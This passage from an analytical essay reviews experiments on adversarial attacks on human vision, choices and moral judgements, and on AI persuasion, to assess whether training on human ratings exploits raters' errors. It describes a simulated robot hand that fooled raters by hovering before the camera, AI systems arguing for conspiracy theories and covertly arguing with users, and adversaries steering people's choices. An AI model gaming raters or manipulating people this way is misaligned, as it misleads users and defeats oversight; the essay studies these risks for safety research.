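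Veerabadran and colleagues also ran the older cat-or-dog task without a time limit, at a budget of 32. Fifty people got 13.5% of pictures wrong when the pattern was upright and 8.9% when it was inverted. The researchers concede that the upright pattern may have hidden some of the features that distinguish cats from dogs, which would also explain part of the effect at short viewing times.

### Attacks designed with robustified networks

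Researchers found much larger effects when they changed the kind of network used to design the attack. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared an ordinary network with robustified ones. Davis read the result as a hopeful sign about robustified networks, but it is also the strongest evidence that a limited change to a picture can change what people report seeing.

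Their budget limits the ℓ2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the individual changes:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{D} \delta_i^2}$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has *D* = 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. The Euclidean distance between an all-black picture and an all-white one is 388, and between two unrelated photographs it is typically about 130. Gaziv and colleagues concentrated on changes of norm up to 30, because random changes of that size barely affect people. According to the supplement to their paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people misclassified 13.4% of pictures with random noise of norm 30, against 11.6% of clean ones.

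The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine animal categories. Changes generated using an ordinary network hardly affected their answers, even at a norm of 30. With changes generated using a robustified network, about 90% of answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. When the changes targeted a category chosen in advance, participants chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect. The attack also succeeded 55% of the time on everyday photographs from outside the network's training data.

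At a budget of 20, the supplement reports much the same rate of disruption when people viewed the images for longer, up to 800 milliseconds. This makes haste a less likely explanation for the result, though a rater usually has minutes.

One can dispute whether a change of norm 30 is small. Spread evenly, it moves every pixel value by about 0.08, or 20 steps out of 255. An attacker can also concentrate the change by moving every value by 0.3 inside a square of 57 by 57 pixels. That change has a norm just under 30, and the square is probably large enough to sketch a faint but recognisable animal.

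Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) had raised this objection against earlier work in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*. Citing Tramèr and colleagues, they point out that with an ℓ2 budget above 20, anyone can fool people by pasting in the target object, without a model of vision. They convert the 2018 budget of 32 steps to an ℓ2 budget of 48.7. The blending control in the 2023 experiment only partly answers the objection, because a faint overlay of a whole photograph is a weaker attack than a small object in the right place. The robustified network adds a way to work out where and how to draw on any starting picture, without any data on human answers.

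Gaziv and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, because their networks only approximate human vision. They also leave open whether every photograph can be changed slightly so that people see it as any given category. Image changes had to be about twice as large for people as for a comparable robustified network to cause the same level of disruption.

### Neurons react to smaller changes than people report

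Guo and colleagues looked for sensitivity to small image changes in the brain by recording from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Each day they showed the monkey clean and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each, fitted an artificial network made robust to such changes to the responses, and used it to design stronger changes for the next day. After six days they compared the sites with single units in artificial networks, measuring how far a change of a given size could shift each response relative to its normal variation.

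Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons. Units in two robustified networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The true gap between the robustified networks and the neurons may be wider, because the attack on the monkey relied on an imperfect model of its brain.

Image changes with a norm of up to roughly 2.5 to 4 were enough to make a neural site respond as strongly to a picture from the category that normally excited it least as to one from the category that excited it most. With changes of norm up to 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for the pictures that normally excited them most. Even changes of norm up to 1 shifted the responses, and these are smaller than turning a single pixel from black to white, which has a norm of √3, or about 1.73. In a separate test, 50 people judged whether two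 pictures shown in succession were identical. With changes of norm 1, they were right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up with three macaques. The researchers made nearly invisible changes to pictures to try to raise the activity of chosen neural sites without affecting the others. One site that fired 54 to 294 times a second for ordinary pictures averaged 514 for the altered ones. When the researchers targeted arbitrary combinations of about ten sites, the intended shift in activity was 2.6 times as large as the unintended one. They also reproduced the MIT logo as a pattern of neural activity by showing altered phone snapshots in quick succession, to imitate how eyes move over a scene.

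Neither experiment shows that a monkey saw anything different. Guo and colleagues suggest that perception may be less robust than commonly assumed, or that it seems steady because some later stage corrects the neurons' errors. The 2023 results on people lend some support to both explanations. A norm of 30 redirects most answers, but people name the target animal less than 10% of the time until the norm reaches about 9, well above the level at which single sites react. This comparison is loose because it crosses species and tasks. The inferior temporal cortex also has around 10 million neurons, so signals from the rest may outweigh those from the few that an experimenter has altered.

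McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) make predictions about human brains in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*. They fitted networks to brain scans of four people and found that attacks on robustified versions transferred from one brain model to another, while attacks on ordinary versions often did not. They have not yet tested the attacks on people.

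### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, call it a myth that people suffer from adversarial examples. Under the definition researchers use for networks, a viewer is vulnerable if, for every photograph they classify correctly and every other category, some change no larger than a small limit ε makes them report that category. An ordinary network's answer can be switched from "banana" to "crocodile" by changing each colour value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wichmann and Geirhos's "crocodile conjecture" is that no change within that limit will make a person say crocodile. They argue that people rely heavily on shape, and that such tiny changes can't significantly alter an object's outline.

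They grant that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown, and they describe an experiment that could prove them wrong. Participants would look straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and have to choose between "banana" and "crocodile". The claim would be wrong if they chose "crocodile" at the limit of 0.01.

They argue that much of what other researchers have called adversarial is something else. Some natural photographs are hard, and everyone makes mistakes on them. Other images are ambiguous, like the drawing that can look like a rabbit or a duck. Visual illusions do involve a mismatch between perception and reality, but each known illusion needs a particular arrangement of shapes or viewing angle. Networks have a more serious problem because an attacker can start from any photograph.

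The 2018 experiment fails this test too, in their view. Viewers identified only about 75% of the clean pictures correctly, the two categories in each pair were similar, and the pictures extended into peripheral vision. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen with bananas and crocodiles under good viewing conditions.

This is fair criticism of claims about how human vision works, but it gives little reason to think raters are safe. A search for high scores needs only one input that people overrate, which can be hard, ambiguous or illusory. It doesn't have to turn an arbitrary starting point into an arbitrary target. Even if the conjecture were true of every photograph ever taken, a search that could use any picture could still find some that mislead people.

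The conjecture also sounds as if it contradicts the 2023 experiment, in which people reported a category chosen in advance about 60% of the time. The two use different measures of size. The conjecture limits the largest change to any single value, which is the ℓ∞ norm, whereas Gaziv and colleagues limited the ℓ2 norm. For a picture with *D* values, the two are related by

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{D}\,\|\delta\|_\infty = \sqrt{150{,}528}\times 0.01 \approx 3.9$$

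If no value in the picture changes by more than the conjecture's limit of 0.01, the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most 3.9. A budget of 30 is nearly eight times as large, and a change that uses all of it must move at least one value by 0.077 or more, which breaks the limit. The budget of about 9 at which people began to name the target 10% of the time is also more than twice the 3.9 maximum. The 2023 results therefore don't contradict the conjecture, which doesn't cover changes of norm 30.

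One of the experiments falls within the limit. In it, Veerabadran and colleagues used their smallest budget, which lets each pixel value change by up to 2 steps out of 255, or 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the two pictures differed only in the attack, people's choices shifted very slightly in the direction it was designed to push them. This could happen even if nobody would ever mistake a banana for a crocodile.

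| Source | Viewing time | Largest possible ℓ2 norm | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, Experiment 4, smallest budget | Unlimited | 3.5 | 52% of choices follow the attack (guessing: 50%) |
| Wichmann and Geirhos, conjecture | At least 100–200 ms | 3.9 | Nobody reports the chosen category (prediction) |
| Gaziv and colleagues, targeted attack | 200 ms | 30 | About 60% report the chosen category (guessing: 11%) |
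| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 ms | 48.7 | Errors 4 to 9 points above the inverted control |

Elsayed and colleagues allowed the largest image changes in the table but found a fairly small effect. Although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, their viewers had less time and saw bigger changes than viewers of the images made with robustified networks, and were still misled far less. How closely the network used to make the changes matches human vision seems to matter at least as much as how large the changes can be.

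### Whether people share the networks' mistakes

Networks can guide researchers to human errors only if people and networks make mistakes on some of the same inputs. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) argued that this overlap is surprisingly large. They used 48 synthetic patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a yellow-orange blob labelled a bagel. When people had to guess which of two labels the network had given, they were right 74% of the time. When they had to choose from all 48 labels, about 90% of participants still matched the network more often than expected by chance.

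*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed these data and found much weaker agreement. Choosing from 48 labels, the average participant matched the network on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 participants matched it on half of the patterns. The 90% figure counted anyone who matched the network on two of the 48 patterns as agreeing with it, and by that method blindfolded participants would score about 45%.

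In the first of their new experiments, participants labelled ten of the patterns, choosing from four options each time. They chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when those labels shared some visible feature with the pattern. Guessing would give 25%. For instance, the network labelled a pattern containing a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the rival labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People had apparently been using colour and curvature to rule out implausible answers. Agreement was at chance on static-like images that the researchers generated themselves. It was slightly below chance on patterns that had fooled at least nine of ten networks, when the rival labels again shared visible features with the pattern.

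These results are strong evidence that people don't share the errors of ordinary networks on meaningless patterns. They fit the 2023 finding that attacks from ordinary networks have almost no effect on people. But Dujmović and colleagues did not test robustified networks, and people who don't share a network's errors may still make other errors.

Reznik and colleagues ran the hardest test of robustified networks. They built synthetic pictures to make pairs of these networks disagree. On these pictures, each network in a pair predicted people's answers only at chance level, while people agreed well with one another.

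The networks matched people only 45% to 55% of the time even on pictures that all ten viewers classified alike, so confusing pictures do not explain the result. On answers that participants marked as certain, the networks were right about half of the time, while other viewers' majority verdict was right about 93% of the time. The method of construction did not force every network to fail, because when the researchers simulated viewers whose choices followed one of the networks, that network scored 86% to 88%.

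Each network did better on pictures built against the other three, matching people 65% to 72% of the time, so much of the failure was specific to the network under attack. A robustified network can predict fairly well what people will see in an ordinary picture, or in one that fools some other network, and still be useless on pictures that a search has selected because that network gets them wrong. The 2023 attack worked because it used sensitivities that people and robustified networks share. It could not find errors that only people make, so its failures are weak evidence about how many such errors exist.

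The viewers gave consistent answers to strange synthetic pictures on which good networks contradicted each other, which gives some support to using people as a reference. But nobody had designed these pictures to mislead people, so the viewers were in the same position as the networks that weren't under attack, which also did much better than chance. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that biological visual systems may have adversarial weaknesses of their own, which stay hidden because experimenters can hardly target an individual observer. Their data don't show whether he is right. Agreement among viewers is also weak evidence that people are a reliable reference, since a picture that misled everybody in the same way would produce agreement too.

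### When a changed picture is a different picture

Gaziv and colleagues counted a person's answer as an error if it differed from the label of the original photograph. Tramèr and colleagues had instead faulted the network for keeping the old label when people relabelled an altered digit. So if a photograph of a dog is altered until most people call it a frog, Gaziv and colleagues would count those people as mistaken, while Tramèr and colleagues would accept "frog" as the correct label.

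Elsayed and colleagues saw this difficulty and insisted that an adversarial example must cause a mistake, not just a departure from human judgement. They assumed that their changes were too small to alter an image's true category, and supported this by noting that people with unlimited time generally still saw the original category. This in effect makes a person's considered judgement the standard. A participant who says "snake" after 70 milliseconds and "spider" after a longer look has made a mistake by their own judgement.

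That argument is harder to apply to the attacks of 2023, whose effect persisted at 800 milliseconds. If people still saw a frog after a full minute, no better view would be available to correct them. They would still be wrong about which animal was in front of the camera. But their task was to choose the category that best described the picture, and it is hard to name a better standard for that than what people see. The omelette images used by Veerabadran and colleagues raise the same doubt. The researchers suggest that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical regularities of natural images. If so, the omelette people favoured may really be very slightly more cat-like.

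Elsayed and colleagues conclude that fooling people who have no time limit will require "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans". Photographs offer one, because the experimenter has the original file and an exact record of the changes. Participants could look at the original and altered images and say whether they stand by "frog". Those who take the answer back were, by their own standard, misled. Anyone who keeps it has decided that the question was about how the picture looks now, so for them the attack changed the right answer too.

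## Evidence from choices, moral judgements and persuasion

Attacks on human vision were limited by how closely the network used to create them resembled a human viewer, and none of those networks had been trained on data about people's answers. When an attack targets people's choices instead of their vision, researchers can train the network directly on the choices people make. They can also test moral opinions by rewording a question or by having an AI system argue with someone for 15 minutes. These experiments are closer to what raters do, but it is harder to tell whether a person has made a mistake or only changed their mind.

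### Training a network to steer people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built an attacker for choices in three steps. They started with records of people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions, and fitted a recurrent neural network to them. (A recurrent network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far.) On each trial this "learner model" takes in the person's last action, the reward it brought and whatever is now on the screen, and gives a probability to each action the person might take next. The researchers chose its parameters Θ to minimise

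$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi^{n}_{t}\big(a^{n}_{t}\big)$$

Here $a^{n}_{t}$ is the action that person *n* took on trial *t*, and π is the probability the model assigned to that action. Developers fit reward models to raters' choices on the same principle.

The researchers then froze the learner model and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer it. The adversary selects which rewards or pictures come next, and its score rises whenever the learner model does what the researchers want. Training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many for volunteers, so the researchers used the learner model as a simulated person. Finally, they ran the trained adversary on real people. In two of the three tasks, the learner model tracked each person's actions as they happened, and the adversary used its summary of them to select the next move.

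In the first task, people chose repeatedly between a left and a right square, and saw a smiley or a sad face after each choice. Dezfouli and colleagues picked one square as the target. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward on that trial, but it had to assign each square exactly 25 rewards over the whole task. This rule works like a perturbation budget, because it prevents the adversary from winning by never rewarding the other square. They trained the learner model on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time.

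The adversary timed the target's rewards for trials when the person was likely to pick the target, and the other square's rewards for trials when the person was unlikely to pick that square. One simulated player tended to try the other square, get nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after each of those visits.

The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it steered the algorithm to the target 73% of the time. When they swapped the two adversaries, the one trained on people steered the algorithm to the target only 55% of the time, and the one trained on the algorithm steered the model of people to it 58% of the time. Each adversary had apparently found a weakness specific to the opponent it was trained on.

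The second task tested self-control. On each of 350 trials, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common picture, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare pictures and had no information about the individual person. After training on a model of 770 people, it was tested on 139 new people, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. It put more of the rare pictures towards the end, when people lapse more often, while still spreading them through the session.

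The third was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a human investor receives 20 units and may send any part to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount, and the partner decides how much to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 232 people whose partner repaid at random. They then trained two adversaries to play the partner, one to earn as much as possible (tested on 209 people) and the other to leave both players with equal totals (tested on 155). Each met its goal better than the random partner had. The adversary trained to maximize its earnings repaid generously at first, which brought larger investments, then cut its repayments and sent back nothing in the last round.

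Only the second task contains indisputable mistakes, and the adversary added about two of them in 350 trials. A player who prefers the square that has been paying out is acting sensibly on what they have seen. The adversary gave them a false belief about the squares by showing them a biased sample, but they want smiley faces as much as before. The investors also misjudge a fact, which is whether their partner will keep repaying. It is not hard for the adversary to earn more than a partner who repays at random. Participants were also playing for cents and may not have thought very hard.

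The experiments therefore don't show errors in anyone's values. Their method is more relevant to ratings than their results are. The researchers fitted a model of people to ordinary behaviour, and it was accurate enough for a search to find weaknesses that real people shared. A reward model is a model of people in the same sense. However, Dezfouli and colleagues warn that a search can push such a model into situations unlike its training data, where it predicts people badly. They kept their networks very small to limit this.

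George, Iyer and colleagues followed up in 2026 with *Attractor Inversion*, which used a network with only four hidden units, small enough for them to map how it behaves. They looked for its fixed points, the states it settles into if the same thing keeps happening. In the two-square task, the adversary moved the fixed point for going unrewarded from −0.24 to +1.11. Read as log-odds, that raises the probability of the same choice from 44% to 75%, although the player gets nothing in either case. People's behaviour beforehand partly predicted how far the adversary could steer them (correlation −0.60). About 36% resisted, and they had been nearly indifferent at the start.

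George and colleagues propose an audit based on this. An auditor would fit a tiny network to each user's record and flag anyone whose fixed point had drifted outside the normal range. The auditor wouldn't need to know which choices were right. However, a user who had simply learned something true might also drift, so the auditor couldn't conclude from a flag alone that the user had gone wrong.

### Wording and order in moral judgements

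Rewording a question can change people's moral judgements, even though it is a much cruder attack than a trained adversary's. Some philosophers objected that the early experiments had tested laypeople, and that trained philosophers might do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence. If this defence were right, developers could get more consistent labels by hiring experts.

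*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested it on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. One set of questions adapted a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. Some participants read that program A would save 200 of them, while program B had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read the same options in terms of deaths, so that 600 people would die under program A.

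On the first such problem they saw, 32% of the philosophers chose the risky program when the wording was about saving people, and 79% when it was about people dying. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

Both programs save 200 people on average, so neither answer is plainly wrong. But suppose each philosopher has a correct answer of their own that doesn't depend on the wording. Then at least one group's result must be off by at least half the gap between the two groups, as with the two descriptions of falls at the care home. The gap is 47 percentage points, so at least 23.5% of one group gave an answer that was wrong by their own standard.

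This holds only if both descriptions convey the same facts. Mandel objects that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and a stated number of deaths to mean at least that many, which would make both majorities reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem people saw, but it didn't. Answers to the second problem shifted towards those that other people had given under the opposite wording, as if the first problem were an anchor. They concede that some other rational reading may exist.

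Philosophers who called themselves experts on framing effects showed no smaller effect than the rest, though there were few such experts. The researchers also told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This raised the median time spent on the first problem from 45 to 77 seconds but did not change the size of the framing effect. A minute is a short time for moral reflection, but it is long enough to work out that if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die.

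The same participants judged versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one, somebody flips a switch that diverts a runaway boxcar from five people to one. In another, somebody pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar to save the five. People who judged the switch case first rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average, while people who had just judged another case rated it 4.2. The difference is 0.62 times the typical spread of the ratings (*d* = 0.62). When the switch came first, 24% of participants rated the push and the switch equally bad, compared with 45% when the push came first. The order of the cases affected ethics specialists no less than other participants.

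Part of this could be an honest change of mind. People who judge the switch second have already thought about the push, and may have noticed a similarity that people who judge the switch first had no reason to consider yet. A fairer test asks for a general principle at the end, when everyone has seen the same cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) had asked philosophers in this way about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. After one order, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% after the other. But the later experiment found 59% and 62%, with no clear effect of order. The evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that wording changes their choices.

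Framing effects are smaller when averaged over many experiments. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that compared separate groups, the average *d* was 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.22 means that a random person who read the favourable wording gives a higher rating than a random person who read the unfavourable one about 56% of the time. The philosophers' answers to the disease problem correspond to a *d* of roughly 1.1 by the usual conversion. A search for high ratings would select wordings like that one, so the average over wordings that psychologists happened to try is weak evidence about the worst case.

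Comparing separate groups also hides people who shift in opposite directions. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore gave the same people both wordings for four types of framing. They concluded that, overall, the results strengthen the evidence.

A disgusting smell or taste seems to have little or no effect on how harshly people judge wrongdoing, though psychologists once thought it made them harsher. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* pooled 50 studies and found a *d* of 0.11, which fell to −0.01 after correction for publication bias. Evidently, not every irrelevant influence changes people's judgements, so an attacker would have to find the ones that do.

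### Arguments from AI systems

A new argument, unlike a new wording, can give people a good reason to change their answer. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Recent experiments show that people are rather bad at inspecting reasons, which makes the distinction hard to apply.

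Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with competitive debaters and people who argue professionally. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was human, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. After 43 of the debaters had spent eight hours studying the AI that had outperformed them, it still moved people 4.1 points further than they did.

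The AI's lead vanished when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05).

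Someone who changes their view of a policy after hearing 37 facts about it may well have learned something, and there is no agreed right answer to check the new view against. The main result therefore shows only that people changed their minds. The findings on accuracy come closer to showing an error. False claims moved people about as much as true ones, and an opinion based on a false claim is mistaken in the same way as a rating by someone who wrongly believes a nurse sleeps in the building.

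The effects had also faded when the researchers asked again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A label collected right after the conversation would differ a good deal from one collected months later. The later opinion may be more considered, or people may have forgotten some good arguments.

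In another of their experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new gift. The result shows that the AI can influence what people do as well as what they say, although giving to charity is not an error and people may be glad they did it.

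Most raters read a finished answer instead of holding a conversation. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than fixed messages from the same models, so a fixed message had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

The clearest errors come from an experiment on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI system argue for or against it. The first study had 1,092 participants and used a model whose safeguards had been removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. A fact-checking system classed 91% of the theories as false, so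 most of the people whose belief rose had moved away from the truth. They also rated the misleading arguments as stronger than other participants rated the debunking ones.

A second conversation then corrected the false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant was initially 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, 99% sure after the first conversation, and 10% sure after the correction. By the standard of considered judgement, people who drop a belief once they learn how they came to hold it had been in error. But these participants were corrected by another persuasive AI system rather than finding the error themselves, so some may just have followed whichever argument came last.

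Costello and colleagues then told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It still raised belief by 4.6 points, although only 5.9% of its checkable claims were now clearly false. The remaining false claims may explain some of the increase, but a one-sided choice of true facts can also mislead, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would miss that.

Covert influence has had much weaker effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one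 open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

The open conversation, again, shows only that people changed their minds. The covert arguments come closer to manipulation, because users didn't know that the chatbot was taking a side, but they had almost no effect. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the persuasive power seen in studies has had much effect outside them. These findings are less reassuring about raters than about voters, because a rater is paid to read the whole answer and judge it on the spot, which is much more like a survey experiment than like eight weeks of ordinary life.

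### Whether explicit reasoning catches the mistakes

In the 2018 discussion of Dai's proposal, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave what may be the best reason to doubt that people resemble image classifiers. Shah expected people's quick, intuitive value judgements to be horribly wrong in unfamiliar situations. But people can also reason explicitly and have some idea of what they don't know, which should help them notice when a case is strange. An image classifier that confidently labels a panda a gibbon has no second process for checking its answer.

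Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But the check could fail if both err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe, or if one is so confident that it overrides the other. Even when the check works, it isn't clear what a person who is confused about their own values can safely do next. Dai also thought that wrong but extremely persuasive arguments are adversarial examples for explicit reasoning. The check might stop most manipulation by other people, but Dai doubted that it would hold against a much stronger search. Dai pointed to cults and conspiracy theories as cases where even human manipulators had succeeded.

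Shah largely agreed, but noted that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those humans evolved in. Image classifiers fail even on pictures almost identical to their training data. Dai accepted that people might eventually reach correct judgements by reasoning, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, though perhaps only the few who are especially good at it.

Later experiments partly support both. In Shah's favour, people gave up their new conspiracy beliefs when someone showed them what was wrong, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little teaching about AI makes people harder to persuade. But this is only useful if people resist bad arguments more than good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less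 persuasive.

The philosophers' results are the hardest for Shah to explain. Philosophers are practised at explicit reasoning, many knew the problem, and half had instructions to consider other wordings, yet the framing effect was just as large. The disease problem doesn't look strange, and an alarm for strange cases won't help when someone has chosen an ordinary-looking description for its effect.

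Shah's point about generalisation is strong for engineering and medicine, where a bridge falls down or a patient fails to recover if the reasoning was wrong. Moral arguments are seldom tested this way, so success in those fields is only modest evidence that people reason well about values. Dai's case also has a gap, because nobody has yet shown a wrong moral argument that convinces nearly everyone and survives long, open discussion. The persuasion experiments last minutes, with one persuader and no friends to consult.

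### Virtue neurons and the judgement of a group

An online discussion of the macaque recordings included a thought experiment meant to extend the findings on vision to values. Neurons in the monkey's visual cortex were about as easy to mislead as units in a robustified network. The argument is that the cortex has much the same structure throughout, so a person's concept of "good" is probably about as robust as their concept of "dog". In the thought experiment, a superintelligence arranges somebody's surroundings to make their "virtue neurons" fire as fast as possible. The result would feel extremely virtuous to that person but would not look virtuous to anyone else.

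An optimistic reading of the argument is that if human concepts are no more robust than those of today's networks, a machine could learn a concept of "good" as robust as a person's. The machine would then be as safe a target for a powerful search as a person is, but it is unclear how safe that is.

Each step of the argument is open to question. Similar structure doesn't guarantee similar robustness, and nobody has found a set of neurons whose firing amounts to a judgement that something is virtuous. The thought experiment describes a possible failure but adds no evidence that it occurs.

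It does raise a question that matters for ratings, which is whether a group would resist. If the surroundings had to excite the median person among a hundred, individual quirks might cancel out. A simple model shows how much this would help. Suppose a change δ to a situation raises rater *i*'s score by $u_i\cdot\delta$, where each $u_i$ has length 1 and describes that rater's weakness, and that the attacker's budget limits the length of δ to ε. Against one rater, the attacker can raise the score by ε. To raise the median of 101 raters who start from the same score, the attacker has to move 51 of them at once. If their weaknesses are all unrelated (the $u_i$ are at right angles), the best change is

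$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{51}}\sum_{i=1}^{51} u_i, \qquad\text{which raises each of the 51 scores by } \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{51}} \approx 0.14\,\varepsilon$$

The group cuts the damage about sevenfold, but an attacker with seven times the budget can undo this. If the raters all share the same weakness, the median rises by the full ε and the group gives no protection.

People seem to share most of the weaknesses found in these experiments. A change of wording moved a clear majority of philosophers from the safe program to the risky one, so the median philosopher switched too. The rearranged pictures in the self-control task produced extra errors even though the adversary knew nothing about the individual players. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems beat human persuaders on all ten policies and in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. People do differ, and 36% resisted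 the adversary in the two-square task, but a group's median answer stays the same only if more than half of the group resists.

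## How training on human ratings finds the raters' errors

Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded a network for steering people's choices, and Costello and colleagues told an AI system to argue for conspiracy theories. Developers who train a system on human ratings don't set goals like these. But training that favors whatever scores highest will reinforce overrated answers as readily as good ones, so it can find the raters' errors even when nobody intends to exploit them.

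Dario Amodei and colleagues described an early case in 2017, involving a simulated robot hand. People watched short videos and chose the attempts that looked more like grasping a ball. Training on their choices produced a hand that hovered between the ball and the camera, so it seemed to the raters to be holding the ball.

### Choosing the best of *n* answers

Suppose that a program keeps the highest-rated of a language model's *n* answers, and that one answer in 1,000 is wrong but gets a higher rating than any correct one. The program avoids such answers only if none turns up in the *n* draws, so the chance that it picks one is

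$$1-0.999^{n}$$

This probability is about 1% for 10 answers and 63% for 1,000. The model doesn't write bad answers more often, but each extra answer is another chance for one to appear, and one is enough to be picked as the best.

The example assumes that the overrated answers outscore all others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula that also covers milder errors. If a share *u* of the model's answers score no higher than a given answer, choosing the highest-scoring of *n* answers multiplies that answer's probability by *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The table applies the formula to two kinds of error, each making up one answer in 1,000.

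| Answers drawn | Chance of picking an error that outscores every correct answer | Chance of picking an error that 1% of answers outscore |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.003% |

Answers that raters moderately overrate do the most harm when the search for high-scoring answers is moderate in size. A larger search selects answers with even higher scores, which may be excellent or may be worse errors. Developers therefore learn little about what a large search will return by checking the top-scoring answers from small ones.

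### How far selection can multiply an error

A general bound needs no assumption about which errors people make. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives answer *x* before selection, and *q*(*x*) the probability afterwards. Let *B* be the set of overrated wrong answers, which make up a share ε of what the model writes. If selection makes no answer more than *k* times likelier, then

$$q(B)=\sum_{x\in B} q(x)\;\le\; k\sum_{x\in B} p(x)=k\varepsilon$$

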